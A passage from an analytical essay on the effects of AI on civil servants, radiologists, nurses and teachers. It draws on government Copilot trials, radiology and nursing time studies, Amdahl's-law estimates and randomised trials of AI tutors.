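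In the Work and Pensions survey, 89 percent of users who saved time said they spent it on other work, and in interviews many mentioned projects and strategic planning. These uses are more encouraging than the trackers and summaries in the simulated redesigns, but people may be more likely to mention strategic planning than less impressive work when their employer is asking.

Checking used up some of the time that Copilot saved. Users in the business department spent less time checking emails with Copilot than without it in about half of cases, but they spent more time checking in 30 percent of cases involving presentations and 29 percent of those involving code. Legal and policy staff found Copilot less useful than personnel or communications staff did. One of the legal and policy staff pointed out that every word in a legal text has to be right.

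These results describe old technology. The Work and Pensions trial ended in March 2025, and its evaluation appeared ten months later, in January 2026. The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), which evaluates a different AI assistant, appeared in September 2026, 18 months after that trial ended. Newer models would probably do better at data analysis, the task on which Copilot users did worst relative to their diaries, but they would not shorten the time a department takes to buy, test and approve them.

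### Procurement, old IT systems and data rules

The Copilot trials give some idea of how procurement, old IT systems and data rules hold back adoption, but Ledingham and colleagues do not estimate the effect of each.

Procurement affects which tasks get AI tools first. Copilot was an addition to office software that departments already used, so it was easier to introduce than a new system for handling benefit claims or court cases. The trials therefore mostly covered emails, meetings and documents. Nearly every office worker has these tasks, but AI might save more time on other tasks in a particular job. A tool for one of those other tasks would suit the concentrated group, and Ledingham and colleagues expect it to meet fewer obstacles because it leaves jobs and grades unchanged. But each tool would have to go through procurement separately.

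Old IT systems limit what an AI assistant can do. Suppose the complaints officer's letters are in Outlook but the case history is in a 1990s database that Copilot can't read. Copilot can polish her reply, but she still has to work out what went wrong herself. She could copy the history across by hand, but that would use up some of the time saved and might break the rules on personal data. Exposure scores don't measure these limits.

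Data rules can discourage staff from using AI tools even where the rules permit it. Staff in the business department had access to both Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the department considered suitable for government information, and a separate chatbot called Copilot Chat, which it considered less secure. Many confused the two. Users who were unsure of the rules often became too cautious, and one admitted being more hesitant than necessary for fear that the information might be sensitive. Other civil servants bypass the official tools. In a survey cited in *Why we need a Scaling State* (Hill, 2026), 59 percent of civil servants who used AI did this at least sometimes.

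Hill compares giving civil servants an AI assistant while leaving their jobs unchanged to the way American factories first used electric motors. Motors were on sale in the 1880s but brought the factories little benefit until the 1920s. At first, owners used one motor to turn the same central shaft that a steam engine had turned. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. The comparison fits the small savings in the trials, but it doesn't show that reorganising the work would produce large ones.

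Reorganisation in the Civil Service is slow for reasons unrelated to software. Changing a job's duties can mean changing its grade and consulting staff, and departments have committed to avoiding compulsory redundancies where they can. Resignations and retirements accounted for 74 percent of departures in 2026, so a department that needs fewer people usually has to wait for staff to leave.

The trials also left out many staff whose work the public would notice most. The Department for Work and Pensions is the largest department in Ledingham and colleagues' data, with about 84,000 full-time-equivalent staff, but it gave Copilot trial licences only to central office staff. Jobcentre employees, who interview claimants and work with their records, received none.

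## Radiologists and nurses

Forecasters placed radiologists and registered nurses at opposite ends of the scale of automation risk. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images, spend much of their time looking for patterns in digital pictures, and a famous AI researcher expected machines to outdo them within a few years. Frey and Osborne gave registered nurses a 0.9 percent probability of automation, one of the lowest in their ranking. Yet by 2026 hospitals were struggling to find enough people for both jobs.

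### Hinton's forecast

At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the two other leading AI researchers on stage objected.

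Hinton predicted that software would come to read images better than people, and advised that we stop training radiologists. Gans argues that even if the prediction were right, hospitals could follow the advice only if radiologists did little besides read images and the number of images did not grow much.

The United States had about 10 percent more active radiologists in 2026 than ten years earlier, according to an economist quoted in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had increased its radiology staff by 55 percent since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction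 AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

High pay and unfilled posts show that demand for radiologists has outgrown supply. This shortage could exist even if AI has made radiologists faster, because a new radiologist needs five or six years of specialist training and supply can't respond quickly. But Hinton's advice was bad, because anyone who started training in 2016 finished in time for the shortage.

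Radiologists also use AI. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, about three quarters of all medical AI devices. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48 percent of radiologists used AI in their practice. In a 2025 survey, only 19 percent of respondents who were testing or using AI reported a high degree of success.

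### How well software reads scans

Software overtook radiologists on standard tests soon after Hinton spoke. CheXNet, a model released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Hinton's prediction came true early if it is read narrowly, as a claim about particular findings in carefully chosen images.

Mousa reports that a radiology model's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from hospitals other than the one that supplied its training images. Hospitals use different scanners and record data in different ways. Developers also tend to leave out blurred or ambiguous images, which are the ones doctors most need help with. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labelled surgical staples as bleeding because of the bright streaks they made in the image.

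Breast screening shows that a tool can do well in trials and then disappoint in practice. Early software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms (X-rays of the breast) helped radiologists find more cancers in experiments, and the FDA approved it in 1998. Researchers then examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 American clinics. At the seven that had adopted the software, doctors did 20 percent more biopsies but found no more cancer.

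Part of the problem was how doctors responded to the software. In a 2004 experiment, 20 specialists who read mammograms with the computer's marks found barely half of the cancers, while another group who read the same images without the marks found 68 percent. The gap was widest for cancers the software had missed, presumably because doctors assumed an unmarked image showed no cancer.

Newer software has done much better. In a randomised Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, an AI system scored one group's mammograms for risk. Most images then went to one radiologist and only the riskiest went to two, whereas Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read every image. Radiologists detected 29 percent more cancers in the AI-supported group than in the control group, with 44 percent fewer readings. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark, because the trial measured what radiologists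 and software achieved together with real patients. But it covered only one kind of image, examined for one disease.

Reading screening examinations is also very quick work. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (2026) analysed 219,242 breast screening examinations in Norway, each read by two radiologists. A reading took 41 seconds on average, which the researchers rounded up to a minute. At a minute each, these readings take about 7,300 hours, so software that did all of them would free fewer than five full-time posts across the country's 16 breast centres.

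By 2026, AI systems could also measure tumours, move urgent scans to the front of the queue and sometimes write a preliminary interpretation (Wu, 2026, *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*). Wu warns that doctors can safely delegate a task only if they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. Trainees gain that understanding by reading scans, including the easy ones that AI is most likely to take over.

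### Why hospitals still need radiologists

Most radiology models perform one task on one type of image, such as detecting lung nodules on chest scans. A radiologist checks everything in a scan, including things the referring doctor did not ask about. She would have to run dozens of models to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 percent of models but only a minority of American scans. This obstacle may not last, since developers are working on models that describe a whole image.

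Reading images is also only part of the job. In autumn 2012 an observer followed 14 radiologists at three hospitals in and around Vancouver. The radiologists spent 36.4 percent of their time interpreting images, according to Health Imaging's *Noninterpretative duties gobble more than half of the work day*. They spent the rest on tasks such as supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors, and teaching.

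*The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* later gave a much higher estimate. It averaged the results of the Vancouver study and a study of a trainee specialist in brain imaging, and found that performing and interpreting imaging studies took 66.7 percent of the time. If the Vancouver figure were 36.4 percent, the trainee's would have to be 97 percent, so the category probably includes more than interpretation. The true share also varies between radiologists. One doctor interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez worked night shifts for a decade, reading 150 to 200 studies per shift, which may have left little time for anything else.

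Liability and licensing are obstacles that better software does not automatically remove. The FDA distinguishes between assistive tools, which a doctor has to check, and autonomous ones. The maker of an assistive tool only has to show that it performs as well as products already on the market. An autonomous tool must also detect and reject images it can't read reliably. IDx-DR, one of the few autonomous tools to pass, checks people with diabetes for eye disease. It accepts only adults without an earlier diagnosis, requires sharp photographs taken at a set angle, and otherwise refers the patient to an eye specialist.

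A hospital that used an autonomous tool would also need insurance. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers worry that one software fault could harm many patients at once. Mousa found that insurers' contracts now often cover only images that a licensed doctor has reviewed. The maker of IDx-DR solved this by promising to compensate clinics for the software's mistakes if the clinics follow its instructions.

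A radiologist who is liable for the result has reason to check everything the software does. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz says in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) that "in some ways, detection and triage algorithms can slow radiology down" because someone has to work out which detections are false. Measurements with older software support this. *Interpretation time for screening mammography* reports that each additional mark on an image was associated with about 4 percent more reading time. Saurabh Jha, another radiologist, compares such tools to a passenger who keeps pointing things out to the driver (MedicalBrief).

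Payment rules also discourage hospitals from letting software read scans alone. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that relied on software alone would save the radiologist's time but lose the fee. Payments can also encourage the use of a tool that doesn't work. From 2001 Medicare paid radiologists $7 extra per mammogram for using the early detection software, and by 2010 they used it for about 74 percent of American mammograms, though large studies had found no benefit.

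Some hospital managers think the rules are now the main obstacle. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said the hospitals could immediately replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI. AuntMinnie's opinion article *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* replies that AI is not ready to do this on any meaningful scale. Katz's view is most plausible for breast screening, where the evidence is best, and much less plausible for the many scans for which nobody sells a tested tool.

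### More scans

Radiologists could also become faster without hospitals needing fewer of them, if quicker and cheaper scans led doctors to order more. This happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans within a year. From 2000 to 2008, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 percent, and Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs.

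Shorter waiting times help explain the increase. Before digitisation, a typical X-ray report for a patient discharged from an emergency department took 76 hours, too long to be much use in an emergency. Afterwards it took 38 hours. Faster scanners also contributed, and full-body CT scans, once reserved for exceptional injuries, became common.

In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, the first reason Hinton gave for being wrong was that demand for health care is elastic, so greater efficiency leads to more scans. He also admitted that he had misunderstood the job. His model of a radiologist was a former student who disliked company and only interpreted scans. A year earlier he had told the New York Times that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*.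 He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few difficult ones, and says he doesn't know whether there will be more radiologists or fewer.

Elastic demand is a good reason to doubt forecasts of job losses, but it probably explains little of the growth so far. American radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, when only about half of them used AI and few of those reported great success with it. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage are more likely causes. Issue Number One (2026) found that AI was not yet doing enough to relieve radiologists' heavy workloads. If AI had made scans much cheaper, it would probably have eased those workloads first.

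More scans also require more radiologic technologists, who position patients and operate the machines. O'Donnell and Jones (2026) report in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 technologists, roughly 600 fewer than a labour market of its size would normally have. They run training programmes for such jobs, so they have an interest in the shortage, but the figure comes from a labour-market data company. Where technologists are scarce, reading scans faster shortens the wait for a report but can't much increase the number of scans.

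### A nurse's shift

Researchers measure nurses' work with time-and-motion studies, in which an observer follows a nurse and records what she does and for how long. *How Is Registered Nursing Time Used?* (Ivziku, Vollero and colleagues, 2026) covers 177 complete shifts at five Italian teaching hospitals between 2021 and 2024. It also cites a 2008 American study of 767 nurses. *How much time do nurses have for patients?* followed ward nurses in Australia. The Italian figures for medicines, coordination and records are calculated from the shares that Ivziku and colleagues give within broader categories.

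| Share of nurses' time | Italy | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside care, without medicines | 33% | 19% | 25% |
| Medicines | 16% | 17% | 21% |
| Coordination with colleagues | 9% | 21% | 19% |
| Records | 9% | 35% | 7% |
| Everything else | 33% | 8% | 28% |

The figures for medicines are similar, but those for records differ by a factor of five. American hospitals may require more paperwork, partly for billing. Definitions also affect the figures, because an observer can count a nurse who writes down a blood pressure as either measuring it or keeping records. A study in Wales found that documentation took 10.6 percent of nurses' time, but *Recognising and responding to clinical deterioration in acute hospitals* notes that the study counted some record-keeping under "handover" and "observing physical symptoms".

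Nurses' work also differs between wards of the same hospital. In one Italian hospital, nurses in the medical ward spent 8 percent of their time on indirect care, which includes keeping records, preparing medicines and talking to colleagues, while nurses in the surgical ward spent 41 percent. Nurses in both wards have the same job title and would get the same exposure score.

Generative AI can most easily help with records. It can turn a spoken account into a note, summarise a long file or draft the handover for the next shift. It can do less about coordination, since a nurse who needs a doctor to change a prescription still has to reach the doctor. Software can check doses and warn of dangerous drug combinations, but someone has to prepare the drug, take it to the right patient and make sure they swallow it. Measuring vital signs, dressing wounds and washing patients require someone at the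 bedside.

Even the paperwork is awkward to automate, because nurses do it in short stretches and often alongside other work. In the Australian study, the average documentation task lasted between 63 and 92 seconds. A tool that takes half a minute to open and correct would save little time on such a short entry. *Exploring nurses' multitasking in clinical settings using a multimethod study* found that 40 percent of documentation time overlapped with another activity. A nurse who types while watching a patient would still have to stay if a tool did the typing.

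### How much time AI could save

A simple formula gives the share of working time that would remain if AI sped up part of a job:

time remaining = 1 − p + p/s

Here *p* is the share of time spent on tasks that AI can speed up, and *s* is how many times faster those tasks become. The other tasks still take 1 − *p* of the original time, while the tasks that AI speeds up shrink to *p*/*s*. Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law. However large *s* becomes, the total time never falls below 1 − *p* of the original.

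The speed-up, *s*, has to account for time spent checking. If a report takes ten minutes to write, but five to check and correct after AI drafts it, *s* is 2. It can also be less than 1: if one extra mark on a mammogram adds 4 percent to the reading time, *s* is about 0.96.

The table shows the formula's results for both jobs, using the lower and higher estimates for each. For radiologists, *p* is the share of time spent reading images, or performing and interpreting studies. For nurses, it is the share spent on records.

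| Job and source of *p* | *p* | Time remaining if *s* = 2 | If *s* = 5 | If AI does it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, Vancouver | 36.4% | 82% | 71% | 64% |
| Radiologist, average of two studies | 66.7% | 67% | 47% | 33% |
| Nurse, Italy | 9% | 96% | 93% | 91% |
| Nurse, United States | 35.3% | 82% | 72% | 65% |

The results for the Vancouver radiologists and the American nurses are almost the same, although forecasters rated one job among the easiest to automate and the other among the hardest. The similarity is partly accidental, because the studies define tasks differently. Still, it suggests that people overestimated how much of a radiologist's job was reading images and overlooked how much of a nurse's job was writing. The other two rows of the table are closer to what people usually expect.

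AI can save radiologists time without reducing the number of jobs if demand for scans grows enough. If *s* is 2 and *p* is 36.4 percent, radiologists need 18 percent less time per scan, and 22 percent more scans would keep them just as busy (1/0.818 = 1.22), assuming that their other work grows with the number of scans. Caseloads have already grown by more than that since 2018. With the higher estimate of *p*, the number of scans would have to rise by half, or triple if AI did all of that work. It is hard to be confident that demand would triple.

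### AI note-taking

Many doctors now use AI to write their notes. These tools, often called ambient scribes, record and transcribe the conversation with the patient and draft a note, which the doctor corrects and signs. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), more than 80 percent of 1,692 physicians said they used AI professionally, double the share in 2023. Most of that use was for documentation and summaries. Doctors who like AI may have been more willing to answer, but that can't fully explain such large growth.

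Measured time savings from AI scribes are smaller than the enthusiasm for them might suggest. In a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, published in 2025, 238 doctors either used one of two AI scribes or wrote their notes as usual for two months. One product cut the time spent on notes by about 10 percent compared with the control group, or 12 minutes a day for a doctor who spends two hours a day on notes. With the other, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the saving could grow with use, though they may have chosen the visits where the scribes worked best.

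Some people report much larger time savings on narrower tasks. A radiologist at the Mayo Clinic reports saving 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image with a tool she helped to develop (The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025)). The company Rad AI says that its software, which writes the conclusions of radiology reports, saves close to an hour per shift. Both claims come from people involved in making the products, and neither is based on a controlled comparison.

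The Los Angeles trial did not include nurses, and its result may not apply to them. A doctor's appointment is one conversation that ends in one note, whereas a ward nurse makes dozens of short entries, many of them numbers or ticks on a form, and often works in silence beside a sleeping patient. If AI cut her time on records by 10 percent, she would save about 17 minutes in an eight-hour shift by the American figures and 4 minutes by the Italian ones.

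AI also appears to save other care staff little time. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate that it saved 1 percent of working hours in health care support jobs, such as nursing assistant, in the second quarter of 2026, or about five minutes in an eight-hour shift. The estimate is imprecise because it relies on workers' own reports and has moved between 0.4 and 1.8 percent over the past year, but it has stayed low throughout.

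### AI use among health workers

The US Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55 percent of workers in the Bureau's March 2026 survey had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks. EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, about one in three health workers had used AI at work in the previous week, compared with 41 percent of other workers. The Bureau's summary does not give separate figures for health workers.

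The two accounts are consistent. The Bureau found that 70 percent of workers who had ever used AI for the tasks had done so in the past week. That is about 39 percent of all workers, which falls between EconoTimes' two figures, as expected.

After adjustment for age, education, income and employment, the gap grew from about 8 to 12.2 percentage points. Health workers therefore use AI less than people with similar backgrounds in other jobs. The differences between tasks are informative:

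| Used AI for | Health workers | Other workers | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating ideas | 19.6% | 36% | 22.2 points |
| Administrative tasks | 17.4% | 29.9% | 16.1 points |

If physical work were the only barrier, health workers who had administrative tasks would presumably use AI for them as often as anyone else. The survey can't show whether they do, because it didn't measure how much administrative work each person had. A nursing assistant who does little of it would lower the figure for AI use even if no rule prevented her from using AI and she had the tools. The exact size of the gap is also uncertain because only about one in ten people who received the survey answered it.

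Other surveys show smaller differences or none. Gallup found that 41 percent of health workers used AI in late 2025, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Employee-leader AI use gap persists* describes this as similar to the rate for all employees. The same article cites a report that 46 percent of American nurses used generative AI in their work, by Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells software to hospitals. "Health workers" covers everyone from surgeons to porters, and more than 80 percent of doctors used AI in the American Medical Association's survey, so use must vary widely between jobs.

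Health care employers don't seem to be behind other employers in using AI. In early autumn 2026, 27.6 percent of American health and social care businesses used it, compared with 24.6 percent of all businesses, according to Census data charted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Each business counts once, whether it is a two-doctor practice or a large hospital, so the figures are of little use for judging hospitals. But they make it less likely that low use among health workers is simply due to employers refusing to buy AI.

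In a task-level survey, Bick and colleagues found that AI use is lowest for manual tasks and for direct interaction with people or equipment. They add that some of this work involves care or safety, where liability may discourage AI use. For nurses, the effect of liability is hard to separate from that of the hands-on nature of the work, because hands-on tasks are often also the ones in which a mistake can injure someone.

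### What better robots would change

Better language models can't help much with most of a nurse's shift, because the main obstacle is what Frey and Osborne called perception and manipulation. Some hospitals already use wheeled robots to carry medicines, samples and linen along corridors. These save nurses some walking, but moving around took only 5 to 7 percent of nurses' time in the Australian study, and nurses do much of that walking to reach patients.

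Robots that could work at the bedside would save nurses far more time. In the Italian figures, direct care takes 45 percent of nurses' time, including about 6 points for conversations with patients, admissions and discharges. If robots could help with the other 39 points and software with the 9 percent spent on records, *p* would rise from 9 to 48 percent. Doubling the speed of all these tasks would save 24 percent of a nurse's time instead of 4 or 5 percent.

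Robots that lift patients would have to be extremely reliable. A hospital can tolerate a delivery robot that sometimes gets stuck in a lift, but not a robot that drops one patient in a thousand. They would also have to cope with frightened or confused patients who move unexpectedly. If a nurse had to supervise the robot, much as radiologists check what software has marked, it might protect her back without saving her any time.

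Bedside tasks are also hard to separate. A nurse washing a patient sees the first signs of a pressure sore, and one bringing him tablets may notice that he no longer knows where he is. If a robot only washed patients or handed out tablets, someone else would have to visit separately to check for these problems. To save the full 24 percent, the robot would have to detect them itself and call a nurse when needed.

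Robots would affect other work in radiology more than the reading of scans. A robot that could position patients safely would ease the shortage of technologists and let hospitals do more scans. Ultrasound would be harder to automate, because the operator moves the probe by hand and has no standard set of angles to follow. Some radiologists also perform procedures, such as guiding a needle or a fine tube through the body while watching it on a screen. Robots that could do this alone would be doing a part of the job that Hinton left out in 2016, when he was thinking only of reading scans.

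## Schoolteachers

Few of a teacher's tasks would need a robot to automate them. Teachers spend most of their time explaining, asking questions and reading what pupils have written, and language models can do all of these. Esnaashari and colleagues found that 86 percent of education staff in the EU had used some form of AI at work, although only 22 percent said their organisation had adopted it. Yet most lessons still consist of one adult in a room with 20 or 30 children, and AI has mainly changed how teachers prepare for them.

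### A teacher's week

The OECD regularly asks lower secondary teachers, who teach pupils of about 11 to 15, how they spend their working week. The 2013 answers describe the job as it was before chatbots:

| Hours per week | Average of all countries | England |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons | 19 | 20 |
| Planning | 7 | 8 |
| Marking | 5 | 6 |
| Pastoral care, including contact with parents | 4 | 3 |
| General administration | 3 | 4 |
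| Meetings, school management, clubs and other work | 9 | 10 |
| Total, as teachers reported it separately | 38 | 46 |

The parts add up to more than the total because teachers estimated each one separately. In later rounds, teachers again said they spent about half their week teaching.

Planning, marking and administration make up about a third of the hours in the table, so by the formula used for radiologists and nurses, software that did all three would still leave about two thirds of the work. In the OECD's 2024 survey, about a third of teachers used AI, with national shares ranging from roughly three quarters in Singapore to less than a fifth in France. About two thirds of those users had it summarise a topic or produce lesson plans and activities, but only about a quarter used it to mark pupils' work.

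The work of checking probably explains much of this difference. A teacher can see within a minute whether an AI-written quiz is any good, and discard it if it isn't. But to check an AI-generated mark she has to read the essay, which is most of the work of marking it. Reading pupils' work also shows her who misunderstood last week's lesson, so if she delegates the marking she may have to find that out another way.

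National surveys find higher use than the OECD average. *AI*, an article by England's National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER), cites an August 2024 poll in which 57 percent of teachers used AI tools for their work. In a Gallup survey of American public schools, 60 percent of teachers had used AI during the 2024–25 school year, and those who used it every week thought it saved them almost six hours a week.

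### ChatGPT for lesson planning

A randomised trial in England found a much smaller saving. Roy, Poet and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, studied 259 science teachers at 68 secondary schools for ten weeks in the summer term of 2024. Teachers at half of the schools, chosen at random, received a guide to ChatGPT and used the tool to prepare lessons for Years 7 and 8 (ages 11 to 13). Teachers at the other schools agreed not to use generative AI for these lessons. In the last five weeks, the ChatGPT group spent an average of 56.2 minutes a week preparing the lessons and the other group 81.5 minutes, a saving of 25.3 minutes or 31 percent.

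These lessons took up about five hours of a teacher's week. If teachers saved time at the same rate across a full timetable of 20 hours, they would save about 100 minutes, or less than 4 percent of a teacher's working week in England. The American teachers' estimate of six hours covers more kinds of work and newer software, but it relies on teachers guessing how long a task would have taken without AI.

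Even the 31 percent saving is hard to explain by ChatGPT alone. According to *Teachers using ChatGPT*, a statement by the Education Endowment Foundation, the charity that co-funded the trial, teachers used it for only a third of the lessons, usually for a single activity such as a quiz. If all lessons took equally long to prepare, planning time for that third would have had to fall by 93 percent to produce the overall saving. Teachers may have used ChatGPT for the lessons that needed the most preparation. The guide, or taking part in a study about workload, may also have led them to plan more efficiently. However, they used ChatGPT 3.5, the free version at the time, which was far weaker than the models of 2026.

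A panel of teachers compared lesson materials from the two groups without knowing which group had produced them, and saw no difference in quality. The Education Endowment Foundation advises caution about this result because the sample was small. A later trial in Turkey suggests that good materials don't guarantee a good lesson. In that trial, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of private schools for ten weeks in 2025 (Barshay, 2026, *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*). Half of the trial was much like the English one. Randomly chosen teachers received a ChatGPT-based assistant adapted to the national curriculum, and mostly used it to write lecture notes, assignments and exams.

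In a trial led by Alp Sungu, pupils whose teachers were given an AI assistant found lessons slightly less enjoyable, interesting and important than other pupils did. Exam results did not change on average, but they fell among pupils whose teachers had been getting weaker results before the trial. Sungu suspects that strong teachers rewrite what AI gives them while weak ones use it as it is, but the researchers did not test this by watching lessons or examining the materials. Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial measured the effect of one assistant rather than of AI in general.

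### Pupils have to do the work

Pupils have to do part of the work of their own education, which economists call co-production. A radiologist can read a scan while the patient is asleep, but a pupil has to learn fractions herself, however well the teacher explains them. A school can therefore buy an excellent AI tutor and get nothing from it if pupils don't use it, or use it to avoid thinking.

Researchers reported three large randomised trials of AI tutors in 2026. *Teaching with Gemini*, by Google and Fab AI, covers maths lessons in Sierra Leone. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low studied pupils in Tennessee who were behind in maths. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied undergraduates at the University of Maryland in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*.

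| Trial | Participants | How they used the tutor | Effect on results, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils in 48 classes | In pairs, in lessons that teachers built around it | +0.26 after eight weeks of use |
| Tennessee | About 2,500 pupils at 18 schools | If they chose to, during compulsory maths practice | +0.06 per school year |
| Maryland | 2,379 students of 30 instructors | If they chose to, on the course website | −0.37 between classes taking the same course; −0.29 overall |

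The standard deviation measures how widely results are spread. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

In Sierra Leone, teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their weekly maths lessons. Gemini was set to guide pupils rather than give them answers. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked on it with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Teachers also wrote the first prompts for pupils to type in, and they put question starters on the blackboard. The researchers asked for 12 hours of use, and 69 percent of pupils reached that.

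The estimated gain is large but imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Pupils who were already good at maths benefited more, while a pupil one standard deviation below average would gain only an estimated 0.06 or so. Google was testing its own product, though an outside organisation set and scored the exams. The comparison classes had ordinary lessons, so nobody knows how much pupils would have gained from the same careful preparation and pair work without Gemini.

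The Tennessee trial lasted two school years. Pupils practised on Khan Academy, a website with maths exercises, during daily remedial sessions. The site's AI tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away and gave hints but not answers. Ninety-six percent of pupils tried it at least once, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17 percent of sessions that included a mistake.

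Oreopoulos and Low also had the messages classified:

- 39 percent were bare answers to Khanmigo's own questions,
- 24 percent were clicks on suggested prompts,
- 15 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning,
- 13 percent showed little effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer,
- 9 percent had nothing to do with maths; one pupil wanted an essay on the history of pizza.

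In January 2026 Khan Academy made its AI tutor open automatically when a page loaded. Pupils' use of it did not noticeably change, so having to click to open it was evidently not what had stopped them.

Pupils in the programme learned more maths, but only about as much as one would expect from Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Pupils who mastered more skills improved more, but chatting more with Khanmigo was not linked to greater improvement once the researchers accounted for mastered skills. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the site's founder, emphasises a higher figure, a gain of 0.14 for pupils who took part for a full year. That is a fair estimate of what the programme can do for pupils who stay in it, but it combines the effects of the practice and the tutor. Khan had earlier told Chalkbeat that the tutor was a "non-event" for most students.

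The tutor at Maryland may have done harm. It answered questions using materials the instructor had selected. Nearly three quarters of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and less than 1 percent were for feedback on their own work. Students whose courses had the tutor also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments, a drop of 0.90 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues suspect the tutor displaced activities that students would have learned more from.

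The size of the loss is uncertain. The researchers randomly assigned instructors rather than students, and with 15 instructors in each group, a few strict markers could shift the average. Instructors also knew whether their students had the tutor, which could have affected their grading. Differences in grading are less likely to explain the fall in participation, because the website recorded it automatically.

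### Who decides how pupils use the tool

The most obvious difference between the three trials is the teacher's role. In Sierra Leone, using the tutor was the lesson, and the teacher had already given pupils something to ask. In Tennessee and Maryland, pupils had to notice that they were stuck, decide to ask for help and put their confusion into words, all of which weak pupils find especially hard.

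But the trials differ in other ways too. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so Gemini may have had more to add there. In Tennessee, the comparison classes in 14 of the 18 schools already used some practice software. Pupils are also more excited by a new device over eight weeks than by a familiar website over two years. Teachers in Sierra Leone reported that pupils rushed to class for the Gemini lessons, but that excitement may not last.

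Studies that vary the guidance within one setting give better evidence. Gallegos found that encouraging students at a Chilean university to use a course assistant had no effect on their exam results, while guidance on how to learn with it raised their results by 0.21 standard deviations. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found the most promising results when the AI tutor was part of a routine in which pupils had to get several answers right before moving on, although these gains were only marginally significant.

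Teachers can also make pupils practise without controlling every exchange with an AI tutor. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports on 6,000 pupils in Arizona whose teachers could assign them problems on Goblins, a website with an AI tutor that talks and draws. About half did at least two problems a week, which is a modest amount, but often only about 5 percent of pupils use educational software as its makers intend. Regular users scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in maths than similar pupils, though they may already have been more motivated.

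Involving the teacher in setting up the tool isn't always enough. The Maryland instructors chose the course materials and could switch the tutor between answering directly and guiding students, yet grades fell. By contrast, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports gains among 7,200 students whose instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. These instructors started from a problem they had noticed among their students, whereas those at Maryland all received the same assistant. This difference may explain the results, but neither trial tested it.

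### Saving time without saving teachers

AI could save teachers time without letting schools employ fewer of them. The number of teachers a school needs depends mainly on how many classes it has, and an adult has to be in the room with each class even when pupils are working on a screen. That adult keeps order, notices who is upset and is responsible if someone gets hurt.

In England, the law limits classes for five- to seven-year-olds to 30 pupils per teacher, with a few exceptions. Florida's constitution caps core classes at 18 to 25 pupils, depending on their age. A school that used software for all its lesson planning would still need enough teachers to meet these limits.

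Suppose a school has 20 teachers, each of whom teaches for 20 hours a week and saves 100 minutes on planning. Together they save 33 hours, most of a full-time job. If the head teacher cut one post, the other 19 would each teach about one more hour a week to cover its lessons. That hour, with its planning and marking, would take up most of the time each teacher had saved. The school would save a salary, but its teachers would have hardly any less work. In the English trial, teachers mostly used the saved time for other planning and teaching, or to reduce their workload.

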